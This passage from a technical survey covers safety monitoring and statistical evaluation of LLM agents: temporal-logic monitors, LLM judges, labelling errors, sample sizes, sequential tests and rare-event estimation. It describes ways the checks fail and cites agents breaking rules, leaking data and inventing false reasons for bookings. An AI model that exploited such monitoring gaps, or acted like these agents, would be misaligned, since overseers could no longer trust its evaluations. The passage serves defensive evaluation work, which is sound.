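While a run is still going, a monitor needs three verdicts. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses a scheme from earlier work on monitoring software, in which the verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. The verdict on the unsafe run is "violated" from step 4, where its bad prefix ends. The safe run is still undecided after step 5, because the agent could open another file and email its contents. By contrast, an "eventually" rule can become satisfied during a run, but it cannot become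 violated while the run can continue.

Once a run has ended, the evaluator can use finite-trace semantics, in which "always" and "eventually" cover only the recorded steps. A run with no unsafe steps therefore satisfies a rule that the agent must always stay safe. Rules about the next step need a convention for the last state, which has no next step. *SENTINEL* treats such a rule as false at that state, so a robot that must put a pan on the stove right after switching it on fails if the recording ends when it switches the stove on.

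### Deadlines and counters

One of Alamdari and colleagues' test environments is a text game about cooking, in which an agent may take the knife only if it chops, slices or dices something within the next four steps. Because the rule sets a deadline, an automaton can detect a violation by counting steps.

Taking the knife moves the automaton from "idle" to "four steps left". Each later step without cutting lowers the count by one, and cutting returns the automaton to "idle". If the fourth step passes without a cut, the automaton enters "violated". An agent that takes the knife at step 3 and cuts nothing breaks the rule at step 7. A deadline of K steps needs K + 2 states: "idle", K countdown states and "violated". The probability of missing a deadline is then the probability of reaching "violated", P=?[F≤k violated], as for a leak. The ten-minute limit for the household robot in *ProbGuard*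 can be modeled the same way, with elapsed time as the counter.

A rule such as "respond within K steps" needs only one counter if a single response settles all open requests, because the oldest deadline expires first. If each request needs its own response, the automaton needs a counter for each open request. A request that arrives fewer than K steps before the horizon can't produce a violation by then, so an evaluator who wants to include it must let the run continue past the horizon.

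### Who should track the order of events

An evaluator could instead ask an LLM whether the agent broke the rule. Alamdari and colleagues compared this approach with TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), in which an LLM only labels the facts and a program does the temporal reasoning.

TRAC's program uses LTL progression. After each step, it rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must still satisfy. A plain fact becomes true or false according to the labels, and the two operators in the office rule change as follows:

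G φ becomes φ′ ∧ G φ

φ W ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ W ψ))

Here φ′ and ψ′ are φ and ψ after the same rewriting. Call the office rule R. A step with none of the three facts leaves R unchanged. A step with *read* turns it into (¬sent W approved) ∧ R. If *approved* comes next, the left part becomes true and R remains. If *sent* comes next, the left part becomes false, which makes the whole formula false and the verdict "violated". The three possible formulas correspond to the automaton's states "free", "locked" and "violated".

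Progression keeps every rule separate and readable, so an evaluator can see which rule a run broke and can add a rule without rebuilding anything. If the labels are correct, a "violated" verdict is always right. But progression can fail to detect that a formula has become impossible to satisfy. For example, F p ∧ G ¬p can never hold, but progression leaves it unchanged while p is false, so the verdict stays "undecided". Alamdari and colleagues cite an earlier argument that such formulas are rare in practice.

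The comparison used recordings of LLM agents planning truck deliveries, cooking in the text game and doing simulated science experiments. The judges received the recordings and the rules in English, in some versions with examples of compliance and violation. TRAC detected violations more accurately than the largest judges, even when a small model labelled the facts. Giving the judges the correct facts for every step did not reliably help them, so they probably struggled mainly with order and timing rather than with recognising events. However, the correct answers came from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels, so if a formula differed from the English rule, a judge that followed the English lost points.

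A second experiment used invented sequences of random events, such as a red oval appearing beside a deer. The simple rule required event A and then event B at some later step, with a gap of 1 to 1,000 steps between them. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10, and their accuracy fell almost to chance. Frontier models stayed accurate on this rule, but they also got worse as the gap grew on a nested rule with 16 alternative sequences. Increasing the number of rules from 1 to 20 had a similar effect. This matters for agents because one may read a file at step 5 and send an email at step 400, while an automaton stays in its "locked" state between the two steps. The models listed in the paper date from 2024 and 2025 and worked without tools. A current model that wrote and ran its own checking program might do much better.

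During the run, an extended version of TRAC estimates the probability of a violation from the current step. It samples several continuations and uses the share that break a rule within three steps as the estimate. If the estimate is too high, the system intervenes, for example by adding the unfulfilled part of the formula to the prompt in English. At least one kind of intervention reduced violations in every combination of model and environment. However, the sampled continuations contain no new tool results, so the estimate describes what the model would do if its environment didn't respond.

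### Reading facts from the tool calls

Many facts can be labeled without an LLM, because the log already contains the name, arguments and result of every tool call. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) defines a rule language over these records. Its rules can check the order of calls, whether a required call was made, and grounding, which means that every file path, identifier and number in the final answer appeared in some tool result. In the paper's example, two agents give the same answer to a question about a program, but one searched and read the code, while the other answered from the model's memory and fails all three kinds of check.

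Seven models ran 12 kinds of workflow with between 2 and 50 required calls. Each run's score was the weighted share of rules it satisfied, and the models' averages ranged from 0.596 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.909 for Qwen3.5-397B. Every model did worst on the order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on overall order. Some of these failures may be harmless, since models sometimes made calls together that the procedure listed one after another. A run that scores 0.99 still contains a violation, so the score can't be read as a violation rate.

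The same rules can block a call before it happens if the call would change a rule's verdict to "violated". The system leaves undecided rules until the end of the run. When the system blocked a call with a warning but let the agent insist, compliance rose for five of the seven models, and Gemma-4-31B went from 0.789 to 0.961. When it ended a run after three violations of the same rule, three models had their lowest scores.

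Facts also have to refer to the right objects. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use the example of a travel manual that requires an agent to check the distance before booking:

¬booked(x, y) W checked(x, y)

The formula applies separately to each pair of cities, so checking Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. Similarly, approval to email one customer should not permit an email to another.

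A rule can also depend on where the data in a call came from. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) formalises an airline rule that a refund amount must come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. A similar rule could bring the office check closer to the real harm by forbidding only emails that contain data from a confidential file. This would be harder to check, because anything an LLM has read may have influenced an email it writes freely, whereas the plans in *SOTERIA* keep data in named variables that a program can trace.

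### Many trajectories in one tree

*SENTINEL* runs each household task five times in a simulator and merges the recordings into a tree that branches wherever two runs diverge. It checks CTL formulas on this tree, so "all paths" means these five runs. If the agent is unsafe in 10% of runs, the probability that all five are safe is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and in that case AG ¬unsafe holds on the tree. The paper accordingly describes its method as detecting violations and claims no guarantee.

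For a formula like AG ¬unsafe, the tree gives the same result as five separate checks, but it is faster because the program checks each shared beginning only once. With 100 trajectories, checking took an average of 0.82 seconds on the tree and 18 seconds separately. Estimating the violation probability requires the share of trajectories that were unsafe, which a verdict on the whole tree doesn't give. SENTINEL also reports this share, which was 32.7% for GPT-5.5 in scenes that the researchers had filled with hazards.

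### When the formula is wrong

A program can run correctly and still check the wrong rule if the safety rule was mistranslated. Dantas and colleagues call translation into formal languages the bottleneck of the field, and report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations were semantically correct on Planetarium, a benchmark for translating task descriptions into the planning language PDDL. The lower figure is for GPT-4o without special training, which produced valid syntax 96.1% of the time, and the higher is for the best fine-tuned model. PDDL describes a planning problem, including its starting state and goal, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current models translate safety rules into temporal logic.

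*SENTINEL* measured that more directly. It asked models to translate household rules from English into formulas, then used automata to test whether each translation was logically equivalent to a reference formula. GPT-5.5 matched the reference in 71.4% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 76.4%, with no syntax errors. Small open models mostly failed. Models did well on rules about order and worse on conditional prohibitions such as "if the stove is on, paper must not be nearby". These results are much better than the PDDL figures, but an evaluator who used the translations unchecked would still get about one rule in four wrong.

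People make such mistakes too. One of SENTINEL's own illustrations requires that a robot that picks up a knife must then cut, and after cutting must put the knife down:

G(KnifeHeld → X Cut) ∧ G(Cut → X KnifeDown)

X means "at the next step", so the formula works only if *KnifeHeld* is true just at the step when the robot picks up the knife. If *KnifeHeld* stayed true for as long as the robot held the knife, it would still be true during the cut, and the formula would require the robot to cut again at the step when it puts the knife down.

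Test cases can catch errors of this kind. Anand et al. have one LLM translate a manual into formulas while another writes short trajectories and labels them compliant or not. A program runs the formulas on the trajectories and returns every disagreement for revision. Anand et al. note that agreement doesn't prove the formulas right, and both models may misread the manual in the same way. In He et al.'s method, an LLM drafts the formulas, and a person then goes through the policy clause by clause to check that every enforceable rule about changing data has one. Their system complied with its formulas in all 207 test tasks, but it blocks any call that would break a formula, so this result doesn't show whether the formulas leave out a rule.

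### When the labels are wrong

Rare violations make labelling errors very costly. Suppose the agent breaks the rule in 0.1% of runs. The check detects 95% of violations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of safe runs (its false positive rate). The measured rate is then:

0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.0109

This is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and only about one flagged run in eleven contains a real violation.

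If the evaluator knows the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f, the standard correction for a measured rate m, familiar from medical screening, is:

true rate = (m − f) / (s − f)

Here the correction gives (0.01094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true rate. But the result depends heavily on f. If the evaluator estimates f as 0.9%, the corrected rate is 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If the estimate is 1.1%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. Even an estimate of f from 10,000 runs known to be safe would have a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the true rate. The correction also assumes that s and f are the same on the new runs as on the runs used to measure them, which may not hold if the agent or the mix of tasks is different.

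The correction divides by s − f, which is small for a weak check, so it magnifies errors in the measured rate. In the SENTINEL experiments, an LLM judge correctly labelled 95% of safe trajectories but missed nearly 83% of unsafe ones, counting as a miss any case where it blamed the wrong part of the run. These results give s ≈ 0.17 and f = 0.05, so the correction multiplies any error by about eight.

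For rare violations, it is usually better to have people review the flagged runs. In 100,000 runs, the check above would flag 1,094, and reviewers would find 95 real violations among them. Because reviewers remove the false positives, the estimate no longer depends on the false positive rate. Dividing 95 by the sensitivity gives the true total of 100 violations. The sensitivity is still hard to measure, because the other five violations are among almost 99,000 unflagged runs, and reviewers would have to read roughly 20,000 of those to find one.

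Errors at single steps add up over a run. If a labeller wrongly marks 1% of steps as *sent*, an agent that spends 50 steps in "locked" has a 39% chance of a false violation, and later correct labels can't undo it. A single missed *read* can hide a real violation. Alamdari and colleagues' labelling models were 98% to 99% accurate in most cases, but only 77% to 79% accurate on the truck deliveries. The largest models did no better there than the smallest, so part of the problem may have been how the researchers defined the facts. The researchers also offer a version of TRAC that resets after each violation, partly because of noisy labels. This version is useful for counting violations within a run, but the violation probability doesn't require that count.

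Agreement between two checks can also be misleading. Elkoussy and Perez compared their grounding check with an LLM judge, and the two agreed on 77.6% of answers. But the check passed 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%, and two unrelated checks with these pass rates would agree on 75.4%. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the judge treats grounding in their sense as necessary but not sufficient. But if the percentages cover the same answers, both passed only about 2.5%, so more than half of the answers that the judge accepted had failed the check. The check also passes any refusal, because a refusal names nothing that needs support.

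The best protection is to base the check on facts that the environment records. A mail server's log shows whether an email went outside the organization, and a list of confidential files shows whether any file the agent opened was confidential. Approval is just as clear if the manager has to press a button, but a chat message like "looks fine to me" has to be interpreted by a person or a model.

### Harms that are hard to write as rules

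Some harms depend on what a message means. An evaluator can write G ¬manipulative, but the formula doesn't help, because the whole difficulty is deciding whether a message is manipulative. Anand and colleagues describe agents that invented an urgent reason to book business class. A program can check that the agent gave a reason, but it can't determine from the call alone whether the reason is true.

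Intent is even harder to check, since the same calls can serve different purposes. An agent that copies a customer database to an outside server may be making a backup or stealing data. A rule can forbid the copying or require approval for it, which prevents the theft but also counts legitimate backups as violations. This may be acceptable if nobody needs to use the server, but a serious nuisance otherwise.

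Other harms don't appear in any single trajectory. Suppose the office agent never reveals the supplier's price but always quotes exactly 20% more. A customer who learns the markup can work out the price. To detect this, the evaluator has to compare runs to see how the quotation changes with the supplier's price. Elkoussy and Perez point out that their logic can't express properties that depend on comparing runs, known as hyperproperties. The evaluator can still test for this one by giving the agent the same request many times at each of two supplier prices and comparing the quotations.

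## Estimating the violation probability from repeated runs

An evaluator who can check a recorded run for violations can estimate the violation probability by running the agent many times and counting the runs that contain one. Computer scientists call this statistical model checking. *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) introduced it to test whether a probability meets a required limit. *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hérault and colleagues, 2004) used it to estimate the probability itself. Researchers developed the method because realistic models often have too many states for a computer to go through them all, as *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) explains. An LLM agent is an extreme case because its state includes all the text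 it has read.

For the office agent and the question P=?[F≤30 leaked], the procedure is:

1. Reset the environment: restore the shared drive, empty the outbox and clear any memory the agent has kept.
2. Draw a task at random from the task distribution.
3. Run the agent until it stops or has made 30 calls.
4. Check the formula on the recorded trajectory.
5. Record 1 if the run leaked and 0 if it did not.
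6. Repeat until a stopping rule, fixed before the first run, ends the test.

Legay and Viswanathan (2009), in *Simulation + Hypothesis Testing for Solving the Probabilistic Model Checking Problem*, compare this to tossing a biased coin to find out how biased it is. Each run is a toss, and the probability p of a 1 is the violation probability. The evaluator needs no model of the agent. In particular, Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, point out that the next state may depend on the whole history, so long as a finite run settles whether the property holds. The Markov assumption therefore isn't needed here. (Properties without a horizon are harder.)

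The method has two restrictions. First, every choice in the test must have a probability, including what a simulated customer does, because sampling can't represent a customer whose choices have no assigned probabilities. Second, nested requirements take a lot of computation. To check that the chance of a leak in the next five steps is at most 5% whenever the agent holds confidential data, the evaluator would need a separate batch of continuations from each point where the agent holds such data. Legay and Delahaye add that the known methods for nested formulas rely on the Markov assumption.

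### Estimating the rate

Suppose v of n runs contain a violation. The natural estimate of p is v/n, and Hoeffding's inequality, which Okamoto proved for this case in 1959, limits how often it is wrong by ε or more:

P(|v/n − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.01 this is 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

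Hoeffding's bound holds for any p, so it gives a wider interval than necessary when p is near zero, where a safety evaluator usually hopes to find it. The standard deviation of v/n is √(p(1−p)/n), which is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks as p approaches zero. The exact binomial interval of Clopper and Pearson accounts for this. Its upper end is the rate at which the probability of v or fewer violations is 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which the probability of v or more is 2.5%. If the office agent leaks in 40 of 1,000 runs, Hoeffding's bound gives an interval for p of 0 to 8.3%, while the exact interval is 2.9% to 5.4%.

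Budde and colleagues calculate that the exact interval needs at most 9,701 runs for a margin of 0.01, about half of Hoeffding's number. That maximum occurs at p = 0.5, while about 1,600 runs are enough near p = 0.04. An evaluator who doesn't know the rate beforehand can allocate part of the 5% error allowance to a pilot test and use the pilot's interval to choose the number of runs for the main test.

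The 95% applies to the procedure, not to any particular interval. If evaluators repeated the whole test many times, at least 95% of their intervals would contain p. Budde and colleagues call a method sound if this holds for every possible p. The textbook interval, v/n ± 1.96·√((v/n)(1−v/n)/n), is not sound, because its width is zero when there are no violations, even after only a few runs.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing whether a changed agent has become worse, also uses the interval for the agent's success rate to reach a verdict. The agent passes if the whole interval lies above the required rate and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. With a required rate of 85%, 45 successes in 50 runs are inconclusive, but 180 in 200, also 90%, are enough to pass. The pass depends on the Wilson interval, an approximation that Budde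 and colleagues list as unsound. The exact interval for 180 in 200 starts just below 85%, which would make the result inconclusive.

### Records with no violations

For a safety test the hoped-for result is v = 0, and the calculation is then short. If the violation probability is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. To support "below 1%" at 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when p = 0.01:

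0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

That makes 299 clean runs. A quick approximation is that n clean runs support a rate below 3/n, so "below 0.1%" takes about 3,000.

This plan needs few runs, but it fails many good agents. An agent with a violation rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of 299 clean runs. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. The evaluator can pass more good agents by allowing one violation, but this raises the required number of runs to 473.

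The evaluator has to choose between the two plans before the runs. Suppose an evaluator starts with the 299-run plan, sees one violation, and extends the test to 473 runs. An agent whose true rate is 1% can now pass in two ways. It can have no violations in the first 299 runs, with probability 0.0495, or exactly one in the first 299 and none in the next 174, with probability 0.0260. Its total chance of passing is 7.6%, not 5%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that, in evaluations of dangerous capabilities, the combined rule needs its own error calculation if the evaluator picks the counts or the acceptance rule after seeing results.

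Their paper also shows that a clean test record may be weak evidence of safety over repeated attempts. They consider a dangerous task with four milestones. An evaluator starts the agent ten times at each milestone, and it fails every time. If an attempt is one try at one milestone and each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these forty failures support, at 97.5% confidence, a chance of at most 1% that it completes the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, they support the same bound for only 10 attempts. Both results assume that the agent is at least as likely to succeed from a prepared starting point as in deployment, which the test doesn't check.

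### Testing against a limit

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to decide whether the rate is acceptable, not estimate it. Suppose the company would accept a leak rate of 1% and must reject one of 2%. Legay and Delahaye call the range between them, where either verdict is fine, the indifference region. Every finite test needs such a region because no practical number of runs can reliably distinguish 0.999% from 1.001%.

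Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, compares the two rates after every run. It uses the ratio of how likely the record so far would be under each:

L = (0.02ᵛ × 0.98ⁿ⁻ᵛ) / (0.01ᵛ × 0.99ⁿ⁻ᵛ)

For errors of 5% in each direction, the agent fails once L reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and passes once L falls to 1/19. The threshold of 19 limits wrong fails because every record that ends in a fail is at least 19 times as likely at a violation rate of 2% as at 1%. The probability of a fail at 2% is at most 1, so the probability of failing an agent whose rate is 1% is at most 1/19, or about 5.3%. By the same argument, the probability of passing an agent whose rate is 2% is at most 1/19. Wald also showed that the two error probabilities add up to no more than the 10% the evaluator asked for.

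In logarithms, each violation adds ln 2 = 0.693 to the total, each clean run subtracts ln(0.99/0.98) = 0.01015, and the boundaries are at ±2.944. An agent with no violations therefore passes after 2.944/0.01015 runs, or 291 when rounded up. Each violation means the agent needs about 69 more runs to pass.

| Runs so far | Passes with at most | Fails with at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | – | 6 violations |
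| 300 | 0 violations | 9 violations |
| 600 | 4 violations | 13 violations |
| 1,000 | 10 violations | 19 violations |
| 1,500 | 17 violations | 26 violations |

Wald also showed that the average final total equals the average number of runs times the average change per run, which lets us calculate the test's average length. If the true rate is 1%, the change per run averages 0.01 × 0.693 − 0.99 × 0.01015 = −0.00312. The test ends at −2.944 with probability 0.95 and at +2.944 with probability 0.05, for an average of −2.65. Dividing −2.65 by −0.00312 gives about 850 runs. At a true rate of 2%, the average change is +0.00391, and the test takes about 680 runs. Both figures are slightly low because a final violation usually carries the total past the boundary.

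A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates would need about 1,570 runs and would pass the agent if it had at most 22 violations. The sequential test saves fewer runs when the true rate lies between the two rates. At 1.44%, the total tends to move neither up nor down, so the test takes about 1,230 runs on average and passes the agent about half the time. A pass therefore makes a rate of 2% or more implausible, but it does not show that the rate is below 1%. An evaluator who wants to claim "below 1%" needs to put 1% at the upper end of the indifference region.

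In this test, lowering the error rates adds fairly few runs, while distinguishing closer violation rates adds many more. When the true rate is 1%, cutting both error rates from 5% to 1% raises the average from 850 runs to about 1,440. Keeping the error rates at 5% but testing 1% against 1.5% instead of 2% raises it to about 2,770. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run of a frontier model at $5 to $15. At $5 each, the 850 runs cost $4,250, while the 18,445 runs required by Hoeffding's inequality cost about $92,000.

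### When runs are not independent

All of these numbers are based on the assumption that the runs are independent and have the same violation probability. With LLM agents, this assumption most often fails because evaluators run a few tasks many times each.

Take again the office agent that leaks with probability 0.4 on one task in ten and never on the others, so that p = 0.04. The leak rate varies between tasks with variance 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4² = 0.0144. The outcome also varies between runs of the same task, by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.024 on average. If the evaluator draws T tasks and runs each one m times, the variance of the estimated leak rate is:

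0.0144/T + 0.024/(Tm)

More repeats shrink only the second term.

| How the evaluator spends 1,000 runs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, once each | 0.6 points |
| 200 tasks, 5 times each | 1.0 points |
| 50 tasks, 20 times each | 1.8 points |
| 10 tasks, 100 times each | 3.8 points |

With 50 tasks, the 1,000 runs provide as much information as 123 runs that were each on a different task. Applying the binomial formula to all 1,000 runs would give an interval almost three times too narrow.

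Repeating the same tasks weakens the evidence from a clean record even more. Suppose the evaluator draws ten tasks, runs each 30 times and finds no leak in 300 runs. The earlier calculation would support a leak probability below 1%. But the chance that none of the ten tasks is risky is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so an agent that leaks 4% of the time would produce this record about one time in three. With 300 separate tasks, each run once, the chance of a clean record would be about one in 200,000.

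The simplest remedy is to draw a new task for every run. If tasks are scarce, the evaluator can compute one rate per task and treat the tasks as the sample. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 146 biology tasks that each agent attempted three times. The best model in the basic set-up, Opus-4.5, succeeded in 38.4% of runs, with a margin of error of 7.1 points. Treating the 438 runs as independent would have given a margin of 4.6 points. But when violations are rare, most tasks will have a rate of zero, and an interval based on the spread of those rates can be as misleading as the textbook interval.

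Repeating a few tasks is fine if the claim is only about those tasks. In the example with 50 tasks, the uncertainty about their average leak rate is about half a percentage point. But it would be a mistake to present the result as a rate for customers' requests in general.

Runs can also affect one another through shared state. If the manager's approval from one run is still in the agent's memory in the next, the agent may send an email it should have held back, or the checking program may count the email as approved. Resetting all of this state can be difficult. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) connects the statistical model checker MultiVeStA to a simulation library. With the earlier version of that connection, modellers might have to find and clean the relevant internal data by hand before each run. The new version builds a fresh model each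 time. An evaluator could similarly start each run of an agent in a new container. Caching by the model's provider is harder to detect from outside. Bhardwaj warns that some providers store responses to identical inputs, so ten apparent repeats may be closer to one.

A hidden condition that affects a whole batch of runs distorts the estimate in a similar way. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme example in which a hidden switch is on with probability r, and every attempt succeeds if it is on and fails if it is off. Two successes in a row then have probability r, whereas independent attempts would give r². If r is 1%, the true probability is a hundred times higher than independence would suggest. For the office agent, the switch could be an email filter that someone misconfigured for the day of the test.

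Providers sometimes update a model without announcing it, so the model may change during a test. If an update comes after the first 500 runs, and the violation rate is 1% in those runs and 3% in the next 500, the average of 2% isn't the rate for either version. Bhardwaj recommends keeping tests shorter than the usual time between updates and running the trials in random order. Random order stops an update from looking like a difference between tasks, but it doesn't reveal which version produced which result. Using a fixed model version is better where the provider allows it.

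Independent runs can still give a misleading result if the evaluator processes them in the wrong order. Many evaluators run agents in parallel and count results as they arrive. In the office agent's chain, a clean run can finish after one call, but a leak takes at least two, so the first results to arrive contain too few leaks. A sequential test could pass the agent on those results alone. Legay and Viswanathan take results from the parallel machines in a fixed rotation, waiting for slow runs instead of skipping them.

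### Looking at the results before stopping

Wald's test allows the evaluator to check the results after every run because its boundaries are calculated for repeated checks. An ordinary interval is not calculated this way, so an evaluator who recomputes it after each run and stops once it is narrow enough will tend to underestimate p when p is small. The interval is then narrowest when the runs happen to include few violations, which makes the evaluator more likely to stop at those points.

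Budde and colleagues show that the shortcut is common and makes even the exact binomial interval unsound. Of the ten tools they surveyed that can run until they reach a requested precision, only two used a provably sound method by default, and MultiVeStA was not one of them.

Stopping an evaluation early can also mislead when tasks come in groups. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) replayed completed benchmark records to find how early an evaluator could have stopped and still reached the same verdict on which of two agents was better. This took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, 25% on τ-bench, and 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. The stopping rule required every group of tasks to appear in rough proportion, because an agent that leads on one software project may trail on the rest. The study compared agents on task success, and stopping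 early is probably more dangerous when measuring violations, because a whole category of risky tasks might come at the end of the list.

An evaluator who wants to check the results repeatedly as runs accumulate can use a confidence sequence. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each check, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the violation probability p. An ordinary 95% interval gives that chance only for a single planned check. Because the guarantee covers every interval in the sequence, the evaluator can stop at any point, for any reason, and report the latest interval.

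One simple construction divides the 5% error allowance among the looks, giving look number j a share of 0.05/(j(j+1)). The shares are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, and they add up to 5% however many looks there are. For an agent with no violations, the upper limits on p are:

| Look | Clean runs | Limit if this were the only look | Limit in the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.99% | 1.22% |
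| 2 | 600 | 0.50% | 0.79% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 0.25% | 0.46% |

Being able to stop at any look widens the limits, but they still shrink towards zero as clean runs accumulate. A more refined method updates after every run and uses likelihood ratios, as Wald's test does. For each candidate rate, the evaluator compares the likelihood of the record at that rate with its average likelihood over all rates, and discards the candidate once the average is 20 times as large. The chance of ever discarding the true rate is at most 1 in 20.

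### Uses on learned agents

*PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) applies statistical model checking to neural agents, which are programs that learned to act by trial and error in simulated environments. None of these agents used an LLM. The tool works with any environment that follows Gymnasium, a standard interface for such simulations, and chooses a statistical method based on the property being checked and the kind of guarantee the user wants. By default it uses common but unsound methods, though users can request sound ones.

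Gros and colleagues mostly measured performance on eight benchmarks (scores, run length and the chance of reaching a goal), but two of their measurements concerned safety. A simulated car crashed in about 8% of runs, and an agent crossing a grid had an estimated 0.0 probability of hitting an obstacle, with both ends of the interval also rounding to 0.0. For the grid result, the tool used a normal-approximation interval, which met its precision requirement after 1,000 runs. If those runs contained no collision, the exact interval would have extended up to 0.37%. The agent also reached its goal only 49% of the time, and Gros and colleagues conclude from the length of its runs that it often stood still until time ran out, which partly explains why it avoided collisions.

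*AgentAssay* applies Wald's test to LLM agents in online shopping, customer support and programming, but it measures task success rather than safety. In the experiment, the sequential test needed 22 trials where the fixed plan used 100. This 78% reduction was nearly the same for every model and scenario because every trial passed. With no failures, the total moves by the same amount each time and always reaches the boundary at the same trial. The 22 trials are comparable to the 291 clean runs above, and an agent that sometimes fails would need more. Bhardwaj's worked example, for an agent whose success rate has dropped from 90% to 80%, gives an average of 34 trials, but the formula in the paper gives about 54.

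The experiment also couldn't show how well the test detects that an agent has become worse, because no agent's success rate fell. *AgentAssay* has a second method that compares patterns such as the number of steps and the length of the output, and Bhardwaj reports that it detected changes with a power of 86%. Tests with deliberately introduced faults were still in preparation, so it is hard to say how many of those detections were false alarms.

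Blando and colleagues used MultiVeStA to estimate the share of happy residents at each of 60 steps in the Schelling model, a classic simulation of segregation in which residents move house if too few of their neighbours resemble them. They did not measure safety or task success. In one version, a single resident used an LLM, Qwen3.5-4B, to decide which neighbours were similar. Both versions needed 20 simulations, which took about 2 seconds in total without the LLM and 8,917 seconds with it.

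The two versions gave statistically indistinguishable results, but the comparison was very unlikely to detect a difference. The grid held about 320 residents, so one resident's own happiness changes the share by about 0.3 percentage points, and the researchers required only that intervals be no wider than 10 points.

The study is more useful for estimating how long a safety test would take. Twenty simulations were enough because each one averages over hundreds of residents, and the average varies little from one simulation to the next. But a safety test gets only a single 0 or 1 from each run. If each run also took 446 seconds and the runs were done one after another on one machine, the 850 runs of the test between 1% and 2% would take more than four days, and Hoeffding's 18,445 runs would take about three months.

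## Estimating violations too rare to observe directly

An evaluator needs about three million runs without a violation to show, at 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below one in a million. At $5 a run, that costs $15 million. Estimating the rate takes even more runs than setting an upper bound on it. When the violation rate p is small, the relative standard error of v/n is about 1/√(np), so getting it down to 10% requires about 100/p runs, or 100 million if p is one in a million.

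Rates this low still matter for widely used systems. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. A behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would then occur thousands of times a day.

Physicists and engineers have long had methods that need far fewer runs, and researchers have recently adapted several of them to language models. Nearly all experiments so far have tested text generation rather than agents with tools.

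### Sampling from a riskier agent

In importance sampling, the evaluator runs a different agent, called the proposal, which breaks the rule more often, and then corrects for the difference. Write p(y) for the probability that the real agent produces trajectory y, q(y) for the probability that the proposal does, and Φ(y) for 1 if y contains a violation and 0 otherwise. The violation probability is

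μ = Σ p(y)·Φ(y) = Σ q(y)·[p(y)/q(y)]·Φ(y)

The second sum is an average over the proposal's runs, so N of those runs give the estimate

μ̂ = (1/N) × Σ w(yᵢ)·Φ(yᵢ), where w(y) = p(y)/q(y)

The estimate is right on average if the proposal has some chance of producing every violating trajectory that the real agent can produce.

An LLM generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a sequence is a product, and so is the weight:

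w(y) = [p(y₁)/q(y₁)] × [p(y₂ | y₁)/q(y₂ | y₁)] × [p(y₃ | y₁, y₂)/q(y₃ | y₁, y₂)] × …

An agent's trajectory also contains tool results, whose probabilities the evaluator usually doesn't know. If both agents run in the same environment, a tool result has the same probability for both given the same history, so these probabilities cancel in the ratio. The evaluator then needs only the two models' token probabilities.

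Suppose the office agent leaks supplier prices in one run out of a million. In 10% of these leaks it pastes the prices into an email, and in 90% it sends the customer a link to the whole folder. A good proposal makes both kinds of leak 100,000 times as likely, so the agent leaks in 10% of runs and every leak has a weight of 0.00001. If the agent leaks in 100 of 1,000 runs, the estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, which is one in a million. Its standard error is about 9.5% of the rate. Direct sampling would need 111 million runs for the same precision.

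Now suppose the proposal amplifies only the email leak. It pastes the prices in 10% of runs but sends the link with probability one in ten million, less often than the real agent does. About 100 runs in 1,000 contain an email leak, each with a weight of 0.000001, so the estimate is about a tenth of the true rate. The evaluator gets no warning because all the observed weights are equal. In about one test out of 10,000, a link leak appears with a weight of 9, and the estimate jumps to 0.9%, which is 9,000 times the true rate. The estimates still average to the true rate over many tests, but almost no single estimate is close to it.

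Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, divide the variance into two parts that correspond to these two problems:

Var(μ̂) = (μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

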